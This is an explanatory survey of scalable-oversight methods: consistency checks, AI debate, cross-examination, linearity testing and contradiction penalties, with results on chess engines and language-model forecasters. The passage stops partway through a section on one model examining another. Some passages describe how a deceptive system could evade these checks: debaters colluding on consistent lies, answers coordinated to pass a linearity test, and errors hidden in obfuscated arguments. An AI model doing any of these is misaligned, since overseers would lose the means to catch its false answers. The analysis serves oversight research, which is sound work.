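# Consistency checks in scalable oversight: debate, cross-examination and latent-knowledge methods

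## Scalable oversight, consistency checks and debate

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that seeks methods for a weaker supervisor to give reliable feedback to a more capable AI system. The supervisor, or overseer, may be a person or a smaller model, and it has to accept, reject or reward answers that it could not verify one by one. Definitions differ in how large a capability gap they assume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 of using limited human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 of systems that might outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

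The problem arises from how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used technique, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) treats as the technique's basic limitation. The paper distinguishes between using an oversight method to replace or extend the training signal, so that honesty becomes the model's best policy, and using it to catch false statements while the system is in use.

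Software companies already have a mild version of the problem. Programmers submit proposed code changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they are merged. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. After ten months, the company was close to its target and labelled roughly 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. Rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so these figures show no drop in quality, but they count only the faults that somebody noticed.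 *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across many organisations.

A reviewer at such a company must approve work that she has no time to redo. She could probably redo any single change if she had a free day, but with a more capable system she would lack the skill as well as the time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability widens, particularly at machine scale and speed. They plan to use AI systems themselves for part of the oversight.

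The reviewer can still check the AI system's answers against each other without redoing the work. Suppose the system tells her that a change does not modify the customer payment records but, in reply to a separate question, lists the payment table among the tables the change writes to. She can tell that one of the two answers is false without reading the code.

### Consistency checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this kind of observation into a general test. Take a model *f* that gives an answer *f*(*x*) to each question *x*. Each question also has a true answer *y*, which exists even if nobody can look it up. A consistency check pairs a relation *P* among questions with a relation *Q* among answers. A person must be able to verify both relations, and there must be a logical link between them: whenever *P* holds among some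 questions, *Q* holds among their true answers. The model is consistent with respect to *P* and *Q* if, for all inputs,

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

A set of answers that fails the check is a violation.

Their example comes from football. Let *x*₁ be the question of how likely Argentina is to win the 2026 World Cup and *x*₂ the question of how likely it is to survive the group stage. *P* is the fact that a team cannot win the tournament without surviving its group, which anyone who knows the format can confirm. *Q* is the inequality *y*₁ ≤ *y*₂. Because *P* is true, the correct probabilities must satisfy *Q*, whatever they are. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group. An overseer can enforce this without knowing how good Argentina's team is.

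Suppose the model answers 50% for the title and 30% for the group stage. *Q* holds between the true answers but not between the model's answers, so at least one of them is wrong. The overseer could restore *Q* by raising the 30% to 60%, cutting the 50% to 20%, or changing both, and the inequality gives her no reason to prefer any of these changes. To find out which answer is wrong, she needs other knowledge about one of the two questions.

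The same scheme covers many rules. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite must add up to 100%. Two wordings of one question must get the same answer. A forecast of the men's 100-metre world record must not rise from one year to a later one. For two events *A* and *B*, Bayes' rule requires that Pr(*A* | *B*) · Pr(*B*) equal Pr(*B* | *A*) · Pr(*A*), where Pr(*A* | *B*) is the probability of *A* given that *B* happens. Fluri and colleagues used rules like these to find violations in chess engines, language models' forecasts and automated legal judgments.

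A violation shows an error only if *Q* really does follow from *P*, so an apparent inconsistency can be harmless. In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It published both a written paper and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A theorem can have several proofs, so the paper and the code could contain different ones and both be correct. Fluri and colleagues mostly used "hard" rules, which hold without exception. They accepted missing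 some errors so that they could know the violations they found were real.

Consistency across different questions is easy to confuse with stability, which means giving the same answer each time the same question is asked. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can vary between runs, and averaging over several runs reduces this variation. Averaging doesn't help a model that always answers 50% to the title question and 30% to the group-stage question, because its answers are perfectly stable but contradict each other. In their forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues asked the models identical questions four times and concluded that randomness explained less than a fifth of the serious violations.

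Another check compares different models' answers to the same question. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The article's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the results, and it dismissed at least one of the prominent ones as "a serious hallucination". Either that paper or GPT-5.6 Sol is wrong, but a reader can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Agreement would not have settled the matter either, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

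None of these properties is the same as correctness, which means that an answer matches the truth. Correct answers pass every sound check, but so do many incorrect ones. A forecaster that put every probability at 50% would be useless even though it satisfied the World Cup inequality, the rule about opposites, the rule about wordings and Bayes' rule.

### The debate game

Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as a way of finding answers that are confidently wrong, and as a complement to older schemes that try to extract answers that are right. The best known of the older schemes is debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, all three then at OpenAI, proposed a game between two AI systems, with a human overseer as judge:

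1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the whole exchange and decides who won. A possible instruction is to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to win as often as it can.

The debaters can be two copies of one network, which improves by playing against itself, as game-playing programs do. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

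Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge initially prefers Bali. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up. The judge sees only one line of argument from a very large tree of possible ones, rather than every point about each place's beaches and temperatures. The hope is that two strong opponents will steer the debate to the point that matters most.

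The debate scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater that lies should expect to lose, and training should push both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues state that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

It provably holds in some cases, and one of them shows how much consistency checks can achieve. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to some limit, and there are too many for the judge to count. The judge can ask Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and check that they add up to the total. If they do but the total is false, at least one half-count must be false too. Bob names a false one, Alice splits that half again, and so on until the judge can check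 a claim directly. For example, there are six primes from 1 to 16, but Alice claims seven, with four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob objects to the second count. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again objects to the second count. She claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16, Bob objects to the count for 15–16, and Alice has to say which of those numbers is prime. She picks 15, which the judge can divide by three, so Bob wins.

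Sixteen numbers take four halvings and a million take about twenty, so the judge's work grows little even as the task becomes far too large for her to do alone. Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations can handle the class of problems called NP by checking a single system's answer. If she instead watches a debate with perfect play, she can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. Human judges do not behave like algorithms, trained models do not play perfectly, and most questions do not split as neatly as a range of numbers.

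The debaters' opposing interests in step 5 also matter. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all lies. With a zero-sum reward, Bob gains by exposing Alice's false statement even when it fits everything else she has said.

Debate is still mainly a research proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it among the common approaches to oversight but warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

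### Three places for consistency

An oversight scheme can require consistency through the judge's rules, as when the judge of the prime-counting game insists that the halves add up. Irving and colleagues tested a simpler rule in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two search programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other trying to make the judge get it wrong. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won 74.4% of games. When the liar had to commit in advance to a false digit, the figure rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2%, 59.7% and 85.2%, so most of the gain in the four-pixel game came from making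 the liar commit to one digit. However, neither program could misreport a pixel, while a debater using ordinary language can misreport anything.

Cross-examination also checks consistency, by questioning a copy of the debater. A debater that sees an attack coming can reinterpret what it said earlier, which makes a rule against contradictions hard to apply. In cross-examination, the opponent questions a separate copy that has not seen the later course of the debate, and the original is held to the copy's answer. Irving and colleagues suggested a similar idea for amplification, a method related to debate in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. They suggested training the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

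Finally, developers can build consistency into a training objective, without a dialogue. Many learning algorithms already train a model to give matching outputs for altered versions of the same input, typically because correct labels are expensive, as Fluri and colleagues note. In oversight, correct labels may not exist at all. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to assign opposite labels to a statement and its negation. Coherence-based labelling applies the idea to a collection of questions and looks for the set of labels that fit together best.

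## The argument that consistency can strengthen a weak overseer

Oversight schemes that require consistency all rely on much the same argument. A system that gets one answer wrong must either contradict itself somewhere or get other answers wrong to match. An overseer who can't verify the answers one at a time can look for the contradictions instead. The argument has five premises:

1. The overseer can verify relations between answers that she cannot verify singly.
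2. False answers are harder to keep consistent than true ones.
3. The system gives its answers without coordinating them.
4. Someone can find the contradictions that exist.
5. Penalising contradictions pushes the system towards the truth, and not towards errors that agree with one another.

An overseer needs the last premise if she trains the system on the results, but not if she only wants to catch errors in a finished system.

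### How many errors a contradiction reveals

The case for the first premise is that comparing answers often takes far less skill than producing them. A judge who could never count the primes up to a billion can still check whether two half-counts add up to the total. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how computer scientists made this idea precise for programs. They require a tester to run faster than any correct program for the task, so it can't simply redo the calculation.

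However, the overseer can learn only a minimum number of errors from the relations between answers. Suppose she has yes/no answers to 500 pairs of questions, each a question and its negation. The correct answers in a pair are always opposite, so if the system gives the same answer to both questions in 40 pairs, each of those pairs contains exactly one error. In the other 460 pairs, the system is either right both times or wrong both times, so those pairs contain between 0 and 920 errors. The total is therefore between 40 and 960 out of 1,000, and the overseer can't tell from the answers alone whether the system is 96% accurate or 4% accurate.

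She can narrow the range by assuming that the system errs on each answer independently with the same probability *e*. A pair would then clash with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 40/500, or 8%, gives an *e* of about 4.2% or about 95.8%. She would expect about 42 errors or about 958, and could dismiss the higher figure if she trusted the system to be right more than half the time. But independence is hard to defend, because a system that misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand its negation in the same way.

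Spot checks are a better remedy. Suppose she picks 60 of the 460 matching pairs at random and establishes one answer in each, which also settles the other. If the system is right in all 60, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the matching pairs are wrong, which limits the total to about 86 errors. An answer she has established independently of the consistency checks is an anchor.

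Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, finds the same asymmetry when several graders take one test. If two graders disagree, they can't both have a perfect score, but if they agree on everything, any score remains possible. For example, a grader might sort ten items into two classes, *a* and *b*. An evaluation consists of the number of items that truly belong to *a* and the number in each class that the grader got right, so there are 286 possible evaluations. Once the overseer knows that the grader answered *a* four times and *b* six times, only 35 remain, including a perfect score and a score of zero.

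Counting two graders' verdicts can be enough to show that at least one of them is unreliable. Corrada-Emmanuel took 25 comparisons between chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark for language models that act as graders. GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators had each declared a winner or a tie in every comparison, and GPT-4 declared 3 ties while the creators declared 10. Whatever the correct verdicts were, at least one of the two graders must have scored no better than about 46% on at least one type of verdict. An overseer who required at least 50% on every type would know that at least one grader had failed, but not which.

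### How far one anchor reaches

How much one established answer settles depends on how the questions are related. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 yes/no questions and knows, for various pairs, whether their true answers are the same or opposite. If these relations connect all the questions into a single network, which can take as few as 999 relations, only two labellings satisfy them all, and each is the reverse of the other. Establishing one answer therefore settles the other 999. If the relations instead link the questions only in 500 separate pairs, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ consistent labellings, and the overseer would need to establish one answer in each pair.

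This would greatly help a weak overseer, but only if every relation holds. If each of the 999 relations has an independent 0.1% chance of being mistaken, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%. In a network with no spare relations, a single mistake flips every answer linked to the anchor through that relation, without causing any contradiction. Extra relations that close loops can expose such mistakes, but not a mistaken anchor, which makes all 1,000 answers wrong while every relation still holds.

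Most relations between real questions are also weaker than "same" or "opposite". Winning the World Cup implies surviving the group stage, but not the reverse. Suppose 1,000 statements form a chain in which each implies the next. A consistent labelling is then a run of false statements followed by a run of true ones, and since either run can be empty, there are 1,001 such labellings. If the overseer establishes that the 500th statement is true, she also knows that the 500 after it are true, but the 499 before it still have 500 consistent labellings.

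Other arrangements leave even more possibilities. Suppose one statement implies each of 999 others and there are no further relations. If the overseer finds that this statement is true, she knows the others are true as well, but if she finds that it is false, the others can still be true or false in any of 2⁹⁹⁹ combinations.

Consistency constrains beliefs even less when implications hold only with some probability. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older theorem about how doubt accumulates along a chain of inferences. If someone starts from a certainty and takes twenty steps, each of which needs one further premise with a probability of 99%, consistency requires only that the conclusion have a probability of at least 80%.

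### Lies and honest mistakes

An honest answerer can take all its answers from the facts, which are already consistent. A liar has to work out what else would be true if the lie were true, and make this fit what it has already said and whatever the overseer may still ask. In the prime-counting game, Alice had to place her extra prime somewhere, and each placement led to an easier question for the judge. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help detect lies for this reason, though they state as an assumption that honest answers are easier to give.

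The assumption is weakest for errors that follow a simple rule. A historian who dates every event in a reign ten years too late will still get the intervals between events right. A system could also be a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe instead of what the system knows. Its answers would all come from one source too, so they would be about as consistent as that person's beliefs.

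Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's strategy paper, has defended a more modest claim. In an online exchange about debate, a critic asked why anyone who had an honest strategy available wouldn't simply question it and skip the debate. Shah replied that a theorem about debate is a claim that, under certain rules of the game, answering honestly beats any other strategy. A judge who penalises inconsistency under cross-examination gives honest debaters an advantage, so training should encourage honesty. The critic remained unconvinced, partly because a debater can split or merge its sub-arguments, which makes it unclear how much each change of position should count.

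Shah's reply assumes that honest answers are consistent, which is safe for a debater that knows the facts but less safe for one that is unsure of them. It doesn't require every lie to produce a contradiction, because a liar that stays consistent escapes the penalty, but the penalty gives it no advantage over an honest debater.

Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect contradictions even from a model that isn't lying. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from an author who denies it, and the two tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly must treat style as evidence of who is writing. If the first author wrote 70% of the text in one style and 30% of the text in the other, the model will give the same claim a probability of 70% or 30% depending on how the question is phrased. More text of the same kind won't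 remove the contradiction, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

### A proved case: the linearity test

Computer scientists have proved how much a consistency check can establish in one setting. Take a function *f* that gives 0 or 1 for each string of *n* zeros and ones. The function is linear if *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for all strings *x* and *y*, where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Equivalently, there is a fixed set of positions such that the function gives 1 exactly when the string has an odd number of ones in those positions. There are 2²⁰ linear functions on 20-bit strings, or just over a million, one for each set of positions.

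Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for linearity that needs only three answers at a time:

1. Pick two strings *x* and *y* at random.
2. Ask for *f*(*x*), *f*(*y*) and *f*(*x* + *y*).
3. Accept if the first two answers add up to the third.

If *f* passes with probability at least 1 − ε, then some linear function agrees with *f* on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the strings, so a 99% pass rate implies at least 99% agreement. The overseer can estimate the pass rate from a random sample of tests, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the number of strings.

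O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof. Write the outputs as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. For each set of positions *S*, let *c*(*S*) be the average, over all strings, of *f* times the linear function for *S*. This equals 1 minus twice the fraction of strings on which the two functions differ. The squares of all the *c*(*S*) add up to 1, and the probability of passing the test is ½ + ½ Σ *c*(*S*)³. If this is at least 1 − ε, then

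1 − 2ε ≤ Σ *c*(*S*)³ ≤ max *c*(*S*) · Σ *c*(*S*)² = max *c*(*S*).

So *c*(*S*) is at least 1 − 2ε for some *S*, which means *f* differs from the linear function for that *S* on at most a fraction ε of the strings.

The overseer doesn't learn which linear function this is. Suppose the correct function depends on the first three positions, but the system uses only the first two. The system will pass every test and still be wrong on exactly half of all strings.

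The overseer can, however, repair scattered errors with a step called self-correction. To find the value at *x*, she picks a random string *y*, asks for *f*(*y*) and *f*(*x* + *y*), and adds the two answers. Each of these strings, taken alone, is uniformly random, so each answer differs from the nearby linear function with probability at most ε. The sum therefore gives that function's value at *x* with probability at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 1%, she gets the right value at least 98% of the time for every *x*, even where *f* itself is always wrong, and she can improve on this by repeating the step and taking the majority answer. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) also states the converse of the testing theorem, that a function close to linear rarely fails the test, so she won't reject a system over a few scattered errors. But if *f* is close to the wrong linear function,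 self-correction will reliably give her wrong values.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld added a second test to rule out wrong functions. Warmbrand illustrates it with a program that should compute the remainder when *x* is divided by *R*. The linearity test checks that the remainders of two numbers add up to the remainder of their sum, ignoring multiples of *R*. A program that always returns 0 passes this test, and so does one that returns the remainder of 2*x*. Both fail the second test, which checks that raising *x* by one raises the remainder by one, again ignoring multiples of *R*. The second test also compares two answers, but its rule includes a fact that the overseer already knows, so it serves as an anchor.

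Sometimes the first rule already contains enough outside knowledge. In Warmbrand's version for multiplying *x* by a known number, the rule corrects for sums that pass a fixed limit, and the correction includes the known number. A program that consistently multiplies by a different number breaks this rule, so the overseer doesn't need a second test. These proofs rely on a great deal of structure, since any two inputs combine into a third, and the overseer can predict its answer from the answers to the first two. Questions about law or medicine rarely combine in this way.

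### Coordinated answers

The linearity theorem also assumes that *f* is a fixed function, whose answer to one question doesn't depend on what else the overseer asks. A system that sees all three questions can defeat the test by tossing a coin for *f*(*x*), tossing another for *f*(*y*), and giving their sum as *f*(*x* + *y*). It always passes, although its answers don't come from a fixed function.

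Overseers can prevent this more easily with AI systems than with human witnesses. They can start several copies of a model from the same state, ask each one question, and keep the copies from communicating. But isolated copies can still follow the same policy from training. If the model has learned a fixed but false way of answering, every copy's answers will be consistent with it. Mistakes can also match without coordination, as Warmbrand notes about separate programs written for the same task.

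*Toward Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies with Constant Locality* (2020) covers a case between full coordination and none. A *k*-non-signalling strategy may correlate its answers to up to *k* questions, but the probabilities of its answers to any subset of them can't depend on the other questions. The coin-tossing system meets this condition, since each answer alone is "1" half the time regardless of the other questions. If such a strategy passes the linearity test with probability 1 − ε, self-correction turns it into one that is close to linear. However, the corrected strategy handles only half as many questions at once, and the error bound grows exponentially with *k*. Even then, "linear" means only that answers given together add up, so the overseer still can't conclude that the system would answer from the same function next time.

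### Finding the contradictions

Random sampling works for the linearity test because contradictions are common whenever the function is far from linear. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) treats this as the general condition for such tests: a large violation of the property as a whole must produce many small violations that a tester can find by chance.

Other sets of answers can hide a contradiction almost completely. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a circle and a system claims that each is taller than the next. The claims can't all be true, but any 999 of them can. An overseer who samples a few claims at a time will never find a contradiction.

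She could check larger groups, but the work grows quickly. A set of 1,000 answers contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Dragonevskiy notes that checking the probabilities within all groups up to a fixed size takes polynomial time, but that checking a whole collection for coherence is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

The overseer doesn't have to search for contradictions alone. In a debate, the opponent gains by finding them, though the opponent may fail if the other debater hides an error in an obfuscated argument. Developers can also automate the search. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and alters the most promising positions, to look for inconsistent chess evaluations. It found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

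Dragonevskiy trained a small neural network to search for contradictions in a language model's probabilities. The network spread bets over eight candidates at a time. Half were genuine logical relations and half were decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. The network's inputs were the model's probabilities and surface features of the sentences, without labels showing which relations were genuine. During training, the share of its bets on genuine relations rose from about 50% to 75%. The sentences came from templates, so the experiment doesn't show that a network could do the same with ordinary text.

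### Penalising contradictions in training

There is a mathematical argument that removing contradictions helps. Take the contradictory forecasts for Argentina again, 50% for the title and 30% for the group stage. The nearest consistent pair of forecasts is 40% and 40%. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the errors of the two forecasts gives:

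| Outcome | Error at 50% and 30% | Error at 40% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina wins the title | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Argentina survives the group but doesn't win | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Argentina goes out in the group stage | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The total error falls whatever the outcome. Dragonevskiy, building on a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues, shows that this always happens when forecasts are moved to the nearest consistent probabilities. A single forecast can still get worse. If Argentina wins, 40% was a worse forecast of the title than 50%. Training also isn't guaranteed to move a model to the nearest consistent answers. It could equally make the model resemble the forecaster who puts everything at 50%, or one whose confident errors are all consistent with each other.

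Dragonevskiy observed both of these failures in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. Dragonevskiy trained the model on facts with known answers and penalized it for giving a claim and its negation probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, or for giving a claim different probabilities in two question formats. On new claims, the median negation violation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the four training runs became consistent while losing accuracy, and fell to chance on questions that required a chain of simple inferences. Control runs without the penalty averaged 95% on these questions. Sometimes the collapsed model gave every claim a probability of 50%, and sometimes it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer tracked the facts.

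Dragonevskiy then added anchors, a further penalty on the model's distance from the truth for any claim in the contradiction tests known to be true or false. Eight of ten runs now met the stability standard set in advance. Anchors without the contradiction penalty did not reduce disagreement between formats, so the contradiction penalty contributed to the improvement. The model became much more consistent but not clearly more accurate. Its average accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with the penalty and anchors and 83.2% in the control runs, a gap smaller than the usual variation between runs.

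The method was also less reliable on a version of the model with about five times as many parameters. One of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. All these results come from a single-author preprint and a narrow range of template questions, but they show a case where the fifth premise failed without anchors and mostly held with them. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* describes a related failure in methods that look for knowledge inside a model without using labels. Several of these methods found features that were consistent under negation but did not represent truth.

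### Value judgements

Irving and colleagues proposed debate partly as a way for AI systems to learn human goals and preferences that are too complicated to judge directly. An overseer may therefore want to check answers to questions about what is good, fair or worth doing. If those answers violate a consistency rule, the violation shows that at least one of them is wrong only if the questions have true answers and the rule holds among those true answers.

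Some consistency rules seem sound even when people disagree about the right verdict. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if they added crimes to the suspect's record. People disagree about who should get bail, but few would argue that a longer criminal record should make it more likely.

Transitivity is a more general rule. If *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then *A* must be better than *C*. The usual defence is that someone with circular preferences would pay a little to exchange *C* for *B*, a little more to exchange *B* for *A*, and a little more to exchange *A* for *C*, leaving her where she started but with less money. The philosopher John Broome goes further, arguing that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", as it is of "taller than".

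The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that "better than" is always transitive. They use sequences that begin with terrible pain and replace it, step by step, with pain that is slightly milder but lasts much longer. Each step seems to make things worse, yet many people refuse to conclude that the immensely long mild discomfort at the end is worse than the torture at the start. An overseer who accepts transitivity must say that one of these judgements is mistaken, whereas Temkin and Rachels can accept them all and would not count the set as a violation.

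An overseer who is indifferent to framing gives the same verdict on the same options, however they are described. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the options were described in terms of deaths, only 22% preferred the certain option, in which 400 people would die. Most people regard this as a mistake when they see both versions. But the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value one outcome differently under different descriptions, because a description can draw attention to a real reason. An overseer can avoid much of this dispute by varying only details that nobody thinks matter, such as the order of the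 options.

Even undisputed rules leave most of the question open. Every ranking of 1,000 options is transitive, and so is its reverse. The overseer needs anchors to choose among the rankings, and which anchors she can use depends on her question. If she wants to know what is morally right, she might start from judgements that almost everyone holds with confidence, such as that cruelty for fun is wrong. John Rawls proposed adjusting general principles and considered judgements to each other until they agree, which treats such judgements as evidence but allows that any of them could be mistaken. Past societies were confident that slavery was acceptable, so these judgements are weaker anchors than a count of primes that the judge has done herself.

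If the overseer instead wants to know what people prefer, she can ask them, so anchors are easier to find. But the consistency rules are then less secure, since Tversky and Kahneman's respondents did prefer different things when the same options were described differently. People also disagree with one another. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that human judges in MT-Bench agreed only about 80% of the time, but this disagreement is evidence of error only if each comparison has one correct verdict.

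## What checks on many answers catch and miss

Chess engines play far better than any person, so researchers can use them to try consistency checks on judgements that nobody can grade individually. Fluri and colleagues used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win). Even a beginner can see that rotating a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change its rating, and that making the only legal move shouldn't change who is winning. The table gives the share of positions in which two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

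| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Engine's recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large gaps were rare, appearing in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). The rotated boards were random arrangements that seldom arise in serious play, while the other checks used positions from a database of games. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate. Its estimate fell to zero once the move was on the board.

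Leela plays better when it examines more continuations before rating a position, but examining eight times as many reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The genetic algorithm raised the share of severe failures, those with gaps above 0.75, from 0.01% to 0.09%, but it found fewer gaps above 0.05 than random sampling did. An overseer who samples at random will therefore get a fair idea of the typical failure but learn little about the worst ones.

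The language models of 2023 were much less consistent. GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 52.6% of question pairs, compared with 10.9% for GPT-4. The difference was smaller on Bayes' rule, which GPT-3.5-turbo seriously violated in 68.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 58.8%. In the bail test, GPT-3.5-turbo made inconsistent decisions about 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), denying bail to a suspect but granting it when the same suspect had a worse record. Fluri and colleagues attribute this low rate of inconsistency to the small number of facts in each case, which lets a model apply a simple rule.

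### Scoring forecasts as bets

Fluri and colleagues measured each kind of violation on its own scale, which made the violations hard to add up. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) instead used a single scale, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them is certain to win. The trader may change each probability, and earns the logarithm of the new probability of what actually happened minus the logarithm of the old one. If the trader moves both forecasts to 50%, the bet on the winning party loses ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and the bet on the losing party gains ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. The trader makes about 0.04 whoever wins. For an event with probability *p* and its opposite with probability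 *q*, the largest guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)),

which is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a failed check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss 100% by the same ten points but give a profit of 0.057, because the measure treats errors near certainty as more serious.

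They applied ten rules to forecasts from eight language models, using questions about events that had happened by August 2024 but after the models' training data ended. This let them compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score. There were 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that they had generated from news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more consistent forecasters were always the more accurate ones:

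| Measure | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(*A*) · Pr(*B* \| *A*) = Pr(*A* and *B*) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a college-level knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row is the important comparison because better models tend to do better at everything. An ordinary exam predicted forecasting accuracy nearly as well as all ten rules together. The rule about conditional probabilities did considerably better than the exam, but with so few forecasters, some of its lead could be due to chance. On the news questions, models that did better on the rule about opposites, which is the easiest to apply, tended to forecast less accurately. Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its day, failed that rule on 58% of the pairs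 from prediction websites.

### One model questions another

Fixed rules cover only the questions whose relations somebody has written down in advance. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, let a language model choose the questions:

1. An examiner model reads a claim by another model, the examinee, and writes questions about it.
2. The examinee answers them.
3. The examiner may ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
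4. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect.

In one examination, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

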